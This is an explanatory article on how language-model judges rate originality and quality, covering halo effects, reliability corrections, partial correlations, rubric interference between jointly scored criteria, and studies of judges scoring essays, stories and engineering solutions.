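# Can language-model judges rate originality separately from quality?

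## Two scores from one judge, and how to tell whether they differ

A model judge is a language model prompted to score a text or to choose the better of two. Researchers and AI developers use model judges where human grading would be too slow or too expensive, for example to mark student essays or to rank chatbots on open-ended questions. Many of these jobs call for more than one score, so a judge may have to rate both how original a story is and how good it is. Developers also use these ratings in place of human ones to train other models, a practice called AI feedback.

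A developer can use an originality score to find or encourage unusual work if it measures something the quality score doesn't. If it mostly repeats the quality score, the developer is rewarding quality twice and originality hardly at all. The two cases can look much the same in a table of results. Most of the tools for telling them apart come from psychology, where researchers have long had the same worry about human raters.

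### What a judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt contains the task, the response and a rubric, which is the written criteria and scale. Here is a made-up rubric for the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object, in this case a brick:

> Rate originality from 1 to 5, giving 1 for a use that most people would name and 5 for a use that almost nobody would name. Rate quality from 1 to 5, giving 1 if the use would not work or the answer is unclear, and 5 if the use would work well and the answer is clear. Return one whole number for each.

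Under this rubric, "build a garden wall" should score about 1 for originality and 5 for quality, and "eat it for breakfast" about 5 and 1. "Grind it into red pigment for a mural" might score 4 and 4. If a judge instead gives the wall 4 for originality and 5 for quality, the breakfast 2 and 1, and the pigment 4 and 4, all its scores are within the scale and its quality scores are right. But its originality scores track the quality scores, which makes them badly wrong for the wall and the breakfast.

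A developer can ask for both scores in one model call (joint scoring) or make a separate call for each (separate scoring). Some judges only choose between two responses instead of scoring them. For these judges, the question becomes how often they pick the same response as both more original and better.

### Originality, quality and creativity

Originality here means how new or uncommon a response is, and quality means how good it is, either overall or on craft criteria such as coherence and usefulness. Studies with human raters use similar definitions. In *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity* (Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel, 2018), trained raters scored the solutions that 65 student teams wrote to a practical problem. They judged originality by uniqueness, and quality by appropriateness and viability. Agreement among the raters was 0.88 for originality and 0.94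 for quality, where 1 is perfect, so people can learn to apply both definitions consistently.

Creativity combines originality and quality. *Evaluating Creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022) starts from what psychologists call the standard definition, under which a creative idea must be both novel and useful. Both conditions are needed because a random string of words is new but useless, while building a garden wall is a useful but familiar way to use a brick.

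Turning that definition into a number is harder, as Kim and Runco point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. A plain average gives the brick breakfast (5 and 1) a 3, the same as an answer that scores 3 on both counts. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean instead. With equal weights, that is the square root of the product of the two scores, so the breakfast drops to about 2.2 while the other answer stays at 3.

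People also give novelty and usefulness unequal weight when they judge creativity. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues asked participants to rate ideas for novelty and for usefulness in separate blocks, and for creativity at the end. They then estimated how much novelty and usefulness contributed to each person's creativity ratings. For unusual uses of a table or a shoe, the average weights were 0.48 for novelty and 0.08 for usefulness. For real urban planning proposals, they were 0.38 and 0.24. The weights therefore change with the task. A creativity score can correlate with a quality score because quality is part of what "creativity" means, so a high correlation is more worrying when the rubric asks for originality alone.

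Some researchers look for a measure of newness that needs no rater, and perplexity is the usual candidate. It measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), the sum runs over all of them, and p is the model's predicted probability for each token. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, equivalent to four equally likely options at each step. Low perplexity means predictable text. Perplexity is only a rough proxy for originality because it depends on wording as well as ideas. For example, a stale idea can have high perplexity if it is phrased oddly.

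### Why a correlation is not in itself an error

Suppose a judge's originality and quality scores correlate at 0.7 over a few hundred stories. The judge may be failing to separate the two, or the more original stories may also be better written. A writer who takes care over the plot may well take care over the sentences, in which case originality and quality will rise together in any pool that mixes careless and careful work.

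Human scores for originality and quality also correlate, by amounts that depend on the task and on what "quality" covers. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), expert reviewers scored research proposals, and novelty correlated at 0.725 with the overall score but at −0.073 with feasibility. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers scored research ideas after other people had carried them out, and novelty correlated at 0.616 with the overall score and 0.291 with effectiveness. A meta-analysis of group creativity, *Stage 2 Registered Report Personal factors and group creative outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.47 between originality and usefulness, based on only two studies and with an interval from 0.10 to 0.85. Earlier work that Lloyd-Cox and colleagues review often found a negative correlation between novelty and usefulness, which makes sense for tasks like listing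 uses for a brick, where the strangest uses tend to be the least practical.

So there is no single correct value for the correlation between the two scores, and zero is not the target. The fault to look for is halo, in which a general impression pulls a rater's scores on different criteria closer together than the texts warrant. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which tests model judges on student essays, defines halo as correlation among sub-scores beyond what true ability explains. It does not treat raw correlations between sub-scores as evidence of halo, because students who are strong in one part of writing are usually strong in others.

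### Comparing the judge with human raters

The natural benchmark is the correlation between human scores for originality and quality. If the human correlation is 0.45 and the judge's is 0.72, the judge separates the two criteria less than people do.

The comparison is only fair if people and the judge score the same texts on the same rubric. Sunkavalli first compared judges on one set of essays with trained raters on another, and the judges appeared to show more halo. When both scored the same essays on the same traits, the judges showed less. But people are prone to halo too, so a judge that matches the human figure may have copied their bias. It may also have the right correlation and still be wrong about which texts are original.

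Noise complicates matters further. Random error in either score pushes the observed correlation towards zero, so two noisy scores can look more separate than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability is the share of a score's variation that is not noise, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Researchers usually estimate it by having raters score the same texts again or by comparing several raters' scores.

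In an illustrative case, a judge's originality and quality scores correlate at 0.72, and each has a reliability of 0.8. Dividing 0.72 by √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8 gives a corrected correlation of 0.90. Human scores on the same texts correlate at 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.6. Dividing 0.45 by √(0.75 × 0.6), or about 0.67, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.67. Squaring the corrected correlations gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common, which is still much higher for the judge (81%) than for the people (45%).

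This result depends on the human reliabilities. If both had been 0.5, the same observed correlation of 0.45 would correct to 0.90, and the judge would look no worse than people at separating originality from quality. A paper that reports 0.72 for a judge and 0.45 for humans without giving reliabilities therefore provides little evidence that the judge separates them less well.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. Under joint scoring they may not be, because a judge that happens to rate a text generously on one run may raise both scores. This shared noise inflates the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further, occasionally to an impossible value above 1. Taking the two scores from different runs reduces the problem.

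Zhu (2026) notes in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that reliability estimated from repeated runs of one judge on one prompt captures only sampling noise, the random variation in the words a model produces. It leaves out any variation that would come from rewording the instructions. Sunkavalli found that between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat runs came from temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. A developer can therefore push the reliability towards 1 by turning the temperature down, without changing how the judge assesses a text. At reliabilities of 0.98, the illustrative correlation of 0.72 corrects to only 0.73. Human reliability usually means agreement between different people, which is a much stricter test, so a judge's corrected figure isn't directly comparable with a human one unless the study accounted for the difference.

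### Holding quality fixed

A more direct question is whether the originality score tells us anything about human originality ratings that the quality score does not. A partial correlation answers it. It measures how closely two scores track each other after removing the part of each that a third score can predict with a straight line. Write r(O,H) for the correlation between judged originality and human originality, r(Q,H) for that between judged quality and human originality, and r(O,Q) for that between the judge's two scores. Then:

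partial r = ( r(O,H) − r(O,Q) × r(Q,H) ) / √( (1 − r(O,Q)²) × (1 − r(Q,H)²) )

Suppose judged originality correlates with human originality at 0.50, judged quality correlates with human originality at 0.48, and the judge's two scores correlate with each other at 0.90. The numerator is 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.48 = 0.068, and the denominator is √(0.19 × 0.7696), about 0.382. The partial correlation between judged and human originality, controlling for judged quality, is therefore about 0.18. Many studies would report only the 0.50 and call it moderate agreement.

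Judged quality alone accounts for 23.0% of the variation in human originality ratings, and adding judged originality raises that to 25.5%. The originality score adds some information, but the quality score already accounts for nearly all of its apparent success. With 100 texts, the 95% interval around the partial correlation of 0.18 runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.36, so a study of that size could not rule out that the originality score adds nothing.

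A partial correlation that holds quality fixed can err in either direction. If the quality score is noisy, the correction removes too little of quality's influence, which tends to make the originality score look better than it should. If good texts really are more original, the correction also removes genuine agreement about originality. A low partial correlation shows that the originality score adds little to the quality score, but it cannot show how the judge arrived at either score.

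### When scores bunch at the top

All of these correlations can mislead if a judge gives nearly every text a high mark. Scores then bunch at the top of the scale and no longer distinguish one text from another. This ceiling effect lowers the correlation between originality and quality, which a reader may mistake for evidence that the judge keeps the two criteria separate.

Suppose a judge rates 100 stories. For originality, it gives 95 of them a 5 and the other five a 4. For quality, it gives half the stories a 4 and half a 2, and all five stories with the lower originality score are among those given a 2. The correlation between the two sets of scores is still only 0.23, the highest possible however these scores are paired. If the judge gave every story a 5 for originality, the correlation could not be calculated, because those scores would not vary.

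Correcting for unreliability helps little when scores barely vary. A few stray scores then determine the reliability estimate, and dividing by a tiny, unstable number gives a meaningless result. It is better to check the spread of the originality scores first, then their correlation with human originality ratings. If judged originality correlates weakly with judged quality and just as weakly with human originality ratings, the judge has not separated originality from quality.

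A judge's scores may bunch together because the texts really are alike, not because the judge is bad. Zhu simulated a judge that made errors on 4.72% of its yes-or-no checks and varied only how much the answers differed in true merit. As those differences grew, KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, rose from 0.01 to 0.68. The same judge could look useless or fairly dependable depending on which answers it scored. A test of an originality score therefore needs a pool of texts with both clichés and real surprises, and human ratings to confirm that both are present.

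### Changing one thing in the text

Correlations describe whole pools of texts. An experimenter can learn more by editing one property of a text and seeing which score moves. For the brick task, a set of edits might look like this:

| Edit | Originality score should | Quality score should |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a rare use with a common one that works as well, at the same length and polish | fall | stay about the same |
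| Make the use unworkable but just as unusual | stay about the same | fall |
| Tidy up the grammar of an unclear answer | stay about the same | rise |
| Reword a clear answer without changing its idea | stay about the same | stay about the same |

If tidier grammar raises the originality score, the score is partly measuring polish. A judge whose originality score stays the same when the idea is swapped is failing to measure originality. The same judge can have both faults.

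Most tests of model judges look only for the first kind of fault, according to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They change something irrelevant, such as formatting, and check that the verdict holds. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the verdict changes when it should. Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence allowed. Some edits changed the claim, such as by widening it from one basin to all basins or deleting a "may", and others changed only its form. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third did the judging. Three human annotators decided whether each edit had changed what was claimed.

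This gives two numbers for each judge. Stability is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged. Sensitivity is the share of real changes that alter it. Averaged over seven judges, stability was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319, so about two-thirds of real changes did not alter the verdict.

The high stability was partly built in, because Chen and colleagues had each judge give a graded score and then chose the cut-off between verdicts so that stability would be at least 0.90. The main finding is how little sensitivity remained at that level. The judges did respond to real changes, and their verdicts changed about six times as often after a real change as after an irrelevant one. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

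The study also shows how hard it is to write an edit that changes only one thing. Chen and colleagues had to drop two kinds of irrelevant edit, both meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, because the annotators could not agree that the claim had stayed the same. For edits that added detail, agreement was 0.404, below the required 0.75. The remaining stability figure therefore covers no edits designed to add length. This would be a problem in the same test for originality, where elaboration, the amount of detail in which an idea is described, is one of the first things to vary. Experimenters would first have to decide whether a more detailed version of an idea counts as more original.

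Chen and colleagues' proof that stability places no limit on sensitivity in either direction also applies to originality, although the 0.319 figure concerns overclaiming and doesn't estimate how often judges notice a new idea. For example, a judge that gives every story a 4 for originality is perfectly stable across reruns and paraphrases, but it also gives a 4 after someone replaces the plot with a cliché. Averaging many runs makes a score steadier but gives no reason to expect it to respond better to the idea. Sunkavalli found a similar split in essay marking. One or two calls were enough for a dependable score from every judge, but on three of four essay sets, even the best judge was further from a trained rater's marks than a second trained rater was.

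Repeatability was a poor guide to sensitivity among the seven judges too. Three of them had an agreement of 0.97 or more when they graded the same material again, but their sensitivities were 0.408, 0.168 and 0.093. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive, had the lowest agreement with itself, at 0.41. Its finer range of grades may partly explain this, since it makes an exact repeat less likely. Still, a developer who screened these judges for consistency would have rejected the most sensitive one.

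## How scores on different criteria influence each other

### Scoring in one call or several

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. In joint scoring, one score can therefore affect the next. Suppose the brick rubric asks for quality first. The judge reads "build a garden wall" and writes a 5 for quality. When it scores originality, its input includes both criteria and that 5. If the 5 makes a higher originality score more likely, the wall may get a 3 for originality when it deserves a 1.

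Asking for the originality score first keeps the quality score from affecting it, but the prompt still contains the quality criterion. Some judges also write out their reasoning before giving any scores, so remarks about quality can still come before the originality score. If each criterion is scored in a separate call, the originality call contains no quality criterion, reasoning or score, so only the text being rated can link the two scores.

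A standard identity makes the difference precise. It uses covariance, which becomes a correlation when rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Write O and Q for the originality and quality scores that a text gets on one run, and Ō and Q̄ for the averages it would get over many runs. Across a pool of texts:

Cov(O, Q) = Cov(Ō, Q̄) + average over texts of Cov(O, Q | text)

The first term is high if texts with high average originality scores also have high average quality scores. The second is the noise shared by scores produced in the same call, where a run that gives a higher originality score than usual also tends to give a higher quality score. Separate calls make the second term zero, because chance variation in one call does not affect the other. They also remove any effect that the other criterion or its score has on the averages in the first term. The first term then reflects any real link between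 originality and quality in the texts, plus any tendency of the judge to confuse the two, for example by giving polished prose higher originality scores.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the second term even in joint scoring, because the judge then has no randomness. But the judge's first score can still shift its second score in the same way every time.

Most of the evidence on these effects comes from ratings of essays, medical conversations and general answers, not from originality ratings. The same mechanism should affect originality ratings, but the size of the effect may differ.

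### Rubric interference

A survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, defines them as sets of criteria that are, among other things, independent of one another. If that held in practice, the score on one criterion would be the same whichever others came with it. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent tested this in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). They kept the text and the criterion of interest fixed and changed the rest of the list in four ways:

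- Expansion: score the criterion alone, then as part of the full list.
- Subsetting: score it in a short list, then in a longer list that includes the short one.
- Reordering: keep the same list but change the order.
- Noise injection: add criteria written for unrelated conversations.

They call any resulting change in the verdict rubric interference. The judges were four small or mid-sized open-weight models, and for each criterion they wrote a short analysis followed by a verdict. Results for the largest, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, show how often joint and separate scoring agreed:

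| Test set | Criteria per text | Single verdicts that matched | Texts on which all verdicts matched | The same after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | up to 10, met or not met | 88.7% | 36% | 36% |
| ResearchQA (scientific questions) | up to 8, scored 0–4 | 72.0% | 25% | 42% |
| FLASK (general instructions) | 3, scored 1–5 | 70.1% | 41% | 59% |

Chance variation explains little of this, because all four models agreed with themselves at a rate of at least 0.98 when they repeated an evaluation with a different random seed. The interference consists of scattered changes to roughly one verdict in nine, which is less severe than the 36% for HealthBench suggests. If ten verdicts each have an independent 88.7% chance of matching, all ten will match only about 30% of the time.

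FLASK is closer to the task of rating originality and quality, since it has only three criteria and a 1–5 scale. About three in ten scores changed when the criteria were scored jointly instead of separately. Reordering the criteria changed about as many, with 70.3% of scores staying the same, so a joint score depends on the order in which a developer lists the criteria. Two criteria are enough to cause interference. When Qwen3-32B scored ResearchQA answers on two criteria at a time, at least one score differed from separate scoring for 28% of answers. The average change per score was 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

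Letting the judge reason before scoring did not help. Qwen3-14B matched its separate scores on every criterion for 23% of ResearchQA answers without a reasoning stage and 22% with one. Its reasoning often mixed several criteria in one paragraph.

The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. While Qwen3-14B wrote its analysis of the second criterion, about 17% of its attention to the criteria and analyses went to its analysis of the first. This is consistent with earlier analyses influencing later ones, but the measurement covers only ten texts, and attention does not prove influence.

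Interference can also push scores apart. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer separately on each criterion and gave it 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. In joint scoring, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The separate factuality analysis described the concept as accurate but noted the lack of a citation, while the joint analysis criticized the answer for giving no evidence at all. The interference figures include changes like these as well as those that bring scores closer together, so they do not measure halo.

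### Training a judge to resist interference

The same researchers trained the judges, without human labels, to score criteria together as they would score them separately. A judge first evaluates all the criteria in one response. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes the analysis of each criterion with only that criterion in the prompt, and training moves the judge's prediction for each token closer to the copy's.

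On FLASK, this training raised the share of answers with identical joint and separate scores from 41% to 59% for Qwen3-32B. On ResearchQA, the share rose from 22% to 59% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and its average deviation no longer grew with the number of criteria. Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench, where it was already fairly consistent and the met-or-not-met verdicts provided less training signal.

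Making joint scores match separate scores is an improvement only if the separate scores are better. Before training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, 77.3% of the time, while its separate verdicts agreed 72.9% of the time. After training, the joint figure fell to 73.1%, though it rose slightly for the other three models. This is weak evidence about accuracy because GPT-4.1 is also a model judge, but it gives no reason to treat the separate scores as correct. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria may sometimes provide useful context, which their training would remove along with the interference.

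### Does separate scoring make verdicts more accurate?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly studies a cheaper type of classifier, but it also tests three lower-priced language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model scored the texts once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call, and the paper compares both sets of scores with human labels. The test covered 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, with texts from nine collections that included chemistry answers, medical chats, dialogues and essays by English learners.

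Joint and separate verdicts differed in 24.3% of cases for Luna, 11.6% for Gemini and 22.6% for DeepSeek. Unlike the Qwen models, these judges were also fairly inconsistent across identical requests. Repeating the joint requests for about a tenth of the texts changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts. On those texts, switching between joint and separate scoring changed more verdicts than repeating a request did, by 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points. The joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, so unannounced model updates may explain part of the difference.

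The changes had little overall effect on accuracy. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine collections), 16 showed separate and joint scoring to be within five points of each other, seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference. Separate scoring was better for Luna on answers to general questions, by 5.3 points, and for Gemini on assistant replies, by 4.5. Joint scoring was better for Luna and Gemini on the learner essays, by 5.9 and 6.1 points. Only the two essay differences remained clear after the main statistical correction for making so many comparisons.

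The essay gains may reflect less harsh scoring rather than better separation of the criteria. Both judges marked the essays much more harshly than the human raters did, but were a little less harsh in joint scoring. Luna's average went from 1.28 levels below the human scores to 1.05 below, which could raise accuracy by itself. Its accuracy also changed unevenly, rising from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but falling from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

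Separate calls have no general advantage for a developer who only needs accurate verdicts, and with Luna and Gemini they cost about 1.8 times as much as joint scoring. But accuracy on each criterion doesn't show whether a judge's errors on different criteria are correlated, which is the concern with originality and quality.

### Measuring halo in essay scores

Sunkavalli measured how criteria influence each other's scores in a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve model judges scored 2,377 essays. The main halo analysis used 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, in which markers grade each of five criteria from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The judges returned all five scores in one call, with no written reasoning.

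The raw correlations between a judge's five scores averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. To remove the part that comes from strong writers doing well throughout, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay's general quality and the judge's severity:

log( P(k) / P(k−1) ) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability of a score at step k of the scale, θ is the essay's quality, α is the judge's severity and δ is the criterion's difficulty. The term ρ accounts for differences between repeat runs, and τ accounts for some steps of the scale being harder to reach than others.

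A residual is the difference between the actual and predicted score, and residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria. Suppose the model predicts 120 on all five criteria for two essays. If a judge gives the first essay 160 on every criterion and the second 80 on every criterion, its residuals rise and fall together, which counts as halo. If it gives both essays 160 on some criteria and 80 on others, the residuals don't all move together.

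Mean residual halo across the twelve judges was 0.264, well below the raw correlations. It varied widely by judge, from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Residual halo, too, includes more than error. The model gives each essay a single level of general quality, so residuals will be correlated if two criteria really are related in some further way, or if a judge thinks better of an essay than the rest of the panel does.

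This complicates Sunkavalli's same-essay comparison with trained raters. It used two sets of English essays, with one Rasch model per set fitted to the scores of eleven judges and two raters:

| | Model judges, range | Model judges, median | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human in either set, so there is no credible evidence here that model judges are worse than trained raters. But they may not be better. When Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to the human scores alone, the same people had a residual halo of only 0.00 to 0.26. This is probably because eleven of the thirteen raters who determine an essay's estimated quality in the combined analysis are language models. If a human disagrees with them about a whole essay, that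 human's residuals all point the same way, and the statistic counts that as halo. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. He also hadn't planned the same-essay check, and ran it only after the judges had done worse in the first comparison.

The evidence that joint scoring adds to halo is more direct. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each criterion. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. The test was exploratory and the sample was small, but it compared the same judges on the same essays, and halo fell, as one would expect if scores in a single reply affect each other. The judges wrote only numbers, so the effect doesn't require written reasoning.

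### Confusion that separate calls leave in place

About half of the halo in that test remained when the criteria were scored separately. Some of that half may reflect real links between the criteria, but judges can also confuse criteria when they see only one at a time. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed this with an earlier generation of models. The researchers damaged 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data in 18 ways each, such as by adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source. Each kind of damage targeted one criterion, and the judges rated the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria, one by one. Forty human annotators checked on a sample which criteria each edit should affect, and when they had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

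The table shows how far two of the edits lowered GPT-3.5's average scores:

| Criterion | Spelling mistakes added | Fact changed to contradict the source |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.22 | 3.68 |
| Coherence | 1.16 | 2.91 |
| Simplicity | 1.30 | 2.54 |

The spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality scores the most, as they should, but they also lowered scores for coherence and non-contradiction. Changing a fact had a worse effect on unrelated scores. It left the grammar intact, yet grammaticality fell by about three-quarters as much as non-contradiction did. GPT-3.5's scores also barely changed after some edits that should have lowered them. For example, swapping sentences lowered coherence by only 0.15.

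GPT-4 was better at detecting relevant damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst on both.

Hu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Explicitly telling the judge to use only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Asking it to list relevant problems first, or to check its own rating for irrelevant considerations, helped somewhat but not reliably. The confusion persisted even when the prompt left the criterion blank, which suggests that these models applied a default standard of good writing regardless of the rubric.

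These are old models, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones make the same mistakes. But they show that scoring each criterion in its own call can't guarantee that a model judges it separately from the others. Hu and colleagues also left out subjective criteria such as interestingness, which are closer to originality than grammar is.

### Criteria that collapse into one

In the most extreme cases, a judge's scores on different criteria become nearly interchangeable. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all in one call. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlations between criteria,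 averaged over the judges, were above 0.93 for most pairs.

These are raw correlations, so they may partly reflect a real relationship between the criteria, but with a correlation of 0.93 the criteria can provide little separate information. Feuer and colleagues argue that joint scoring is not the cause, because scoring each criterion separately changed the scores dramatically but not the ranking of the models. An unchanged ranking doesn't rule out joint scoring as a cause, however, because the correlations between criteria could fall substantially without affecting the ranking.

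A single general impression doesn't fully explain the judges' scores. If it determined all six, the scores on the five criteria should predict the overall verdict well. They accounted for about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but for DeepSeek-R1-32B only about 10–13% without reasoning and 29% with it. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, and some may come from considerations outside the rubric.

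Feuer and colleagues also compared the judges using Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient that is high when scores on different items rise and fall together. They calculated it for each criterion across the benchmark's questions. Zhu cautions that a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate, because errors that cluster together, such as the same mistake repeated on many questions, can raise alpha.

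An earlier analysis of the same benchmark suggests that some criteria are easier to rate separately than others. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. This method looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations between many scores. Completeness, correctness and style all correlated at 0.80 or more with one underlying variable, which the researchers named "Quality". Conciseness (−0.10) and safety (0.10) had little correlation with it, in safety's case perhaps because few answers raised any safety issue.

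Conciseness scores may have stayed separate from the other scores because conciseness often conflicts with the other criteria. For example, a more complete answer tends to be longer. By the same reasoning, a judge may separate originality from quality more easily when rating uses for a brick, where the two often conflict, than when rating stories.

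## Whether originality scores come apart from other scores in creative tasks

In five studies, model judges rated the originality of engineering solutions, short stories, advertising ideas, unusual uses for objects, and literary texts of a sentence or two. The studies used different judges and statistics, and their results differ.

### How rated examples change a judge's scores

Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, compared how people and language models judged solutions to design problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion. Undergraduates in science and engineering wrote the solutions. At least three raters with engineering training had scored each one for originality, and the researchers treated the consensus of these scores as the true value.

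Each solution then received four new scores from 1 to 5. One was for originality, and the others were for what psychologists often treat as its components: uncommonness (how few people would think of the solution), remoteness (how far it is from everyday ideas) and cleverness (how insightful or witty it is). The human raters were 72 people with science or engineering degrees. About half first saw three example solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5. Two small model judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the same solutions with and without the examples.

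| | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with consensus originality, no examples | 0.44 | 0.60 and 0.67 |
| Correlation with consensus originality, with examples | 0.47 | 0.74 and 0.76 |
| Correlations among the four scores | 0.45 to 0.67 | higher than people's, reaching 0.99 with examples |

The judges predicted the consensus better than the graduates did, and the examples widened their lead. But the examples also made the judges' four scores more similar, and some facet scores became almost identical to the originality score.

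A judge can rate originality more accurately while getting worse at separating it from cleverness, because accuracy is measured only on the originality scores. Suppose experts give four solutions 1, 2, 4 and 5 for originality. Without examples, a judge gives them 2, 3, 2 and 4 for originality and 2, 4, 3 and 3 for cleverness. With examples, it gives them 1, 2, 4 and 4 on both. The correlation between its originality scores and the experts' rises from 0.57 to 0.97, but its cleverness scores add no information because they are identical to its originality scores.

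Two facet scores that correlate at 0.99 measure almost the same thing, so a developer could swap them with little effect. For example, if judged originality correlates at 0.75 with expert originality and at 0.99 with judged cleverness, then judged cleverness must correlate with expert originality at between 0.65 and 0.84.

The prompt may have contributed to this. Each example came with an originality score but no facet scores, so the examples showed how experts used the originality scale but not how a solution could be clever but common. The judge also scored all four criteria together, with originality first. Laverghetta and colleagues did not test scoring each criterion separately, and they tried only one prompt and one small set of examples.

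The true gap between people and judges is probably smaller than the gap between 0.67 and 0.99, because individual human ratings are noisier than those of judges run at temperature 0. If each human score had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.67 to 0.96. But it would raise the lowest human correlation, 0.45, to only 0.64, and human noise cannot explain why the judges' own correlations rose when they saw examples. People's correlations did not generally rise with examples, and their remoteness scores became less correlated with both originality and uncommonness.

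All four scores concern originality, so this study does not show that judges confuse originality with quality. Cleverness comes closest to a quality criterion, because the judge's instructions were to score clear solutions higher than unclear ones. The design task normally also includes an effectiveness rating, which would have allowed a more direct test.

### Stories at the top of the scale

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had their judge score each criterion in a separate call, so scoring the criteria together cannot explain their results. They chose this design after a pilot in which a single call for all the criteria produced high correlations between the scores.

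The study used 100 stories by people, taken from a Reddit writing forum, and 100 by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It rated every story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, and 115 volunteer readers rated the stories on the same dimensions without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the average scores on seven of the dimensions:

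| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

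Readers found the two sets about equally original. The judge gave all 100 AI stories a 5 for originality, creativity, value, elaboration, fluency and effectiveness, even though the stories came from five different models.

The wording of the scale may have made this worse. The prompt reserved a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality being rated. A judge can find clear evidence of some originality in most stories, so this wording does little to separate a fairly original story from a very original one.

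The human stories received a wider range of scores, so Tutone and colleagues used them to measure agreement with readers on each dimension. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is usually lower than the more common Spearman correlation on the same data. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.23 for creativity. For surprise (0.01), novelty, effectiveness and usefulness, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Agreement on originality was higher than on those four dimensions but lower than on elaboration.

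Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human ratings, since each story had an average of only 2.2 readers. Translation also complicates the comparison, because some readers may have rated a machine translation of a story that the judge read in the original. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could read every story in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, and the AI writers translated their own.

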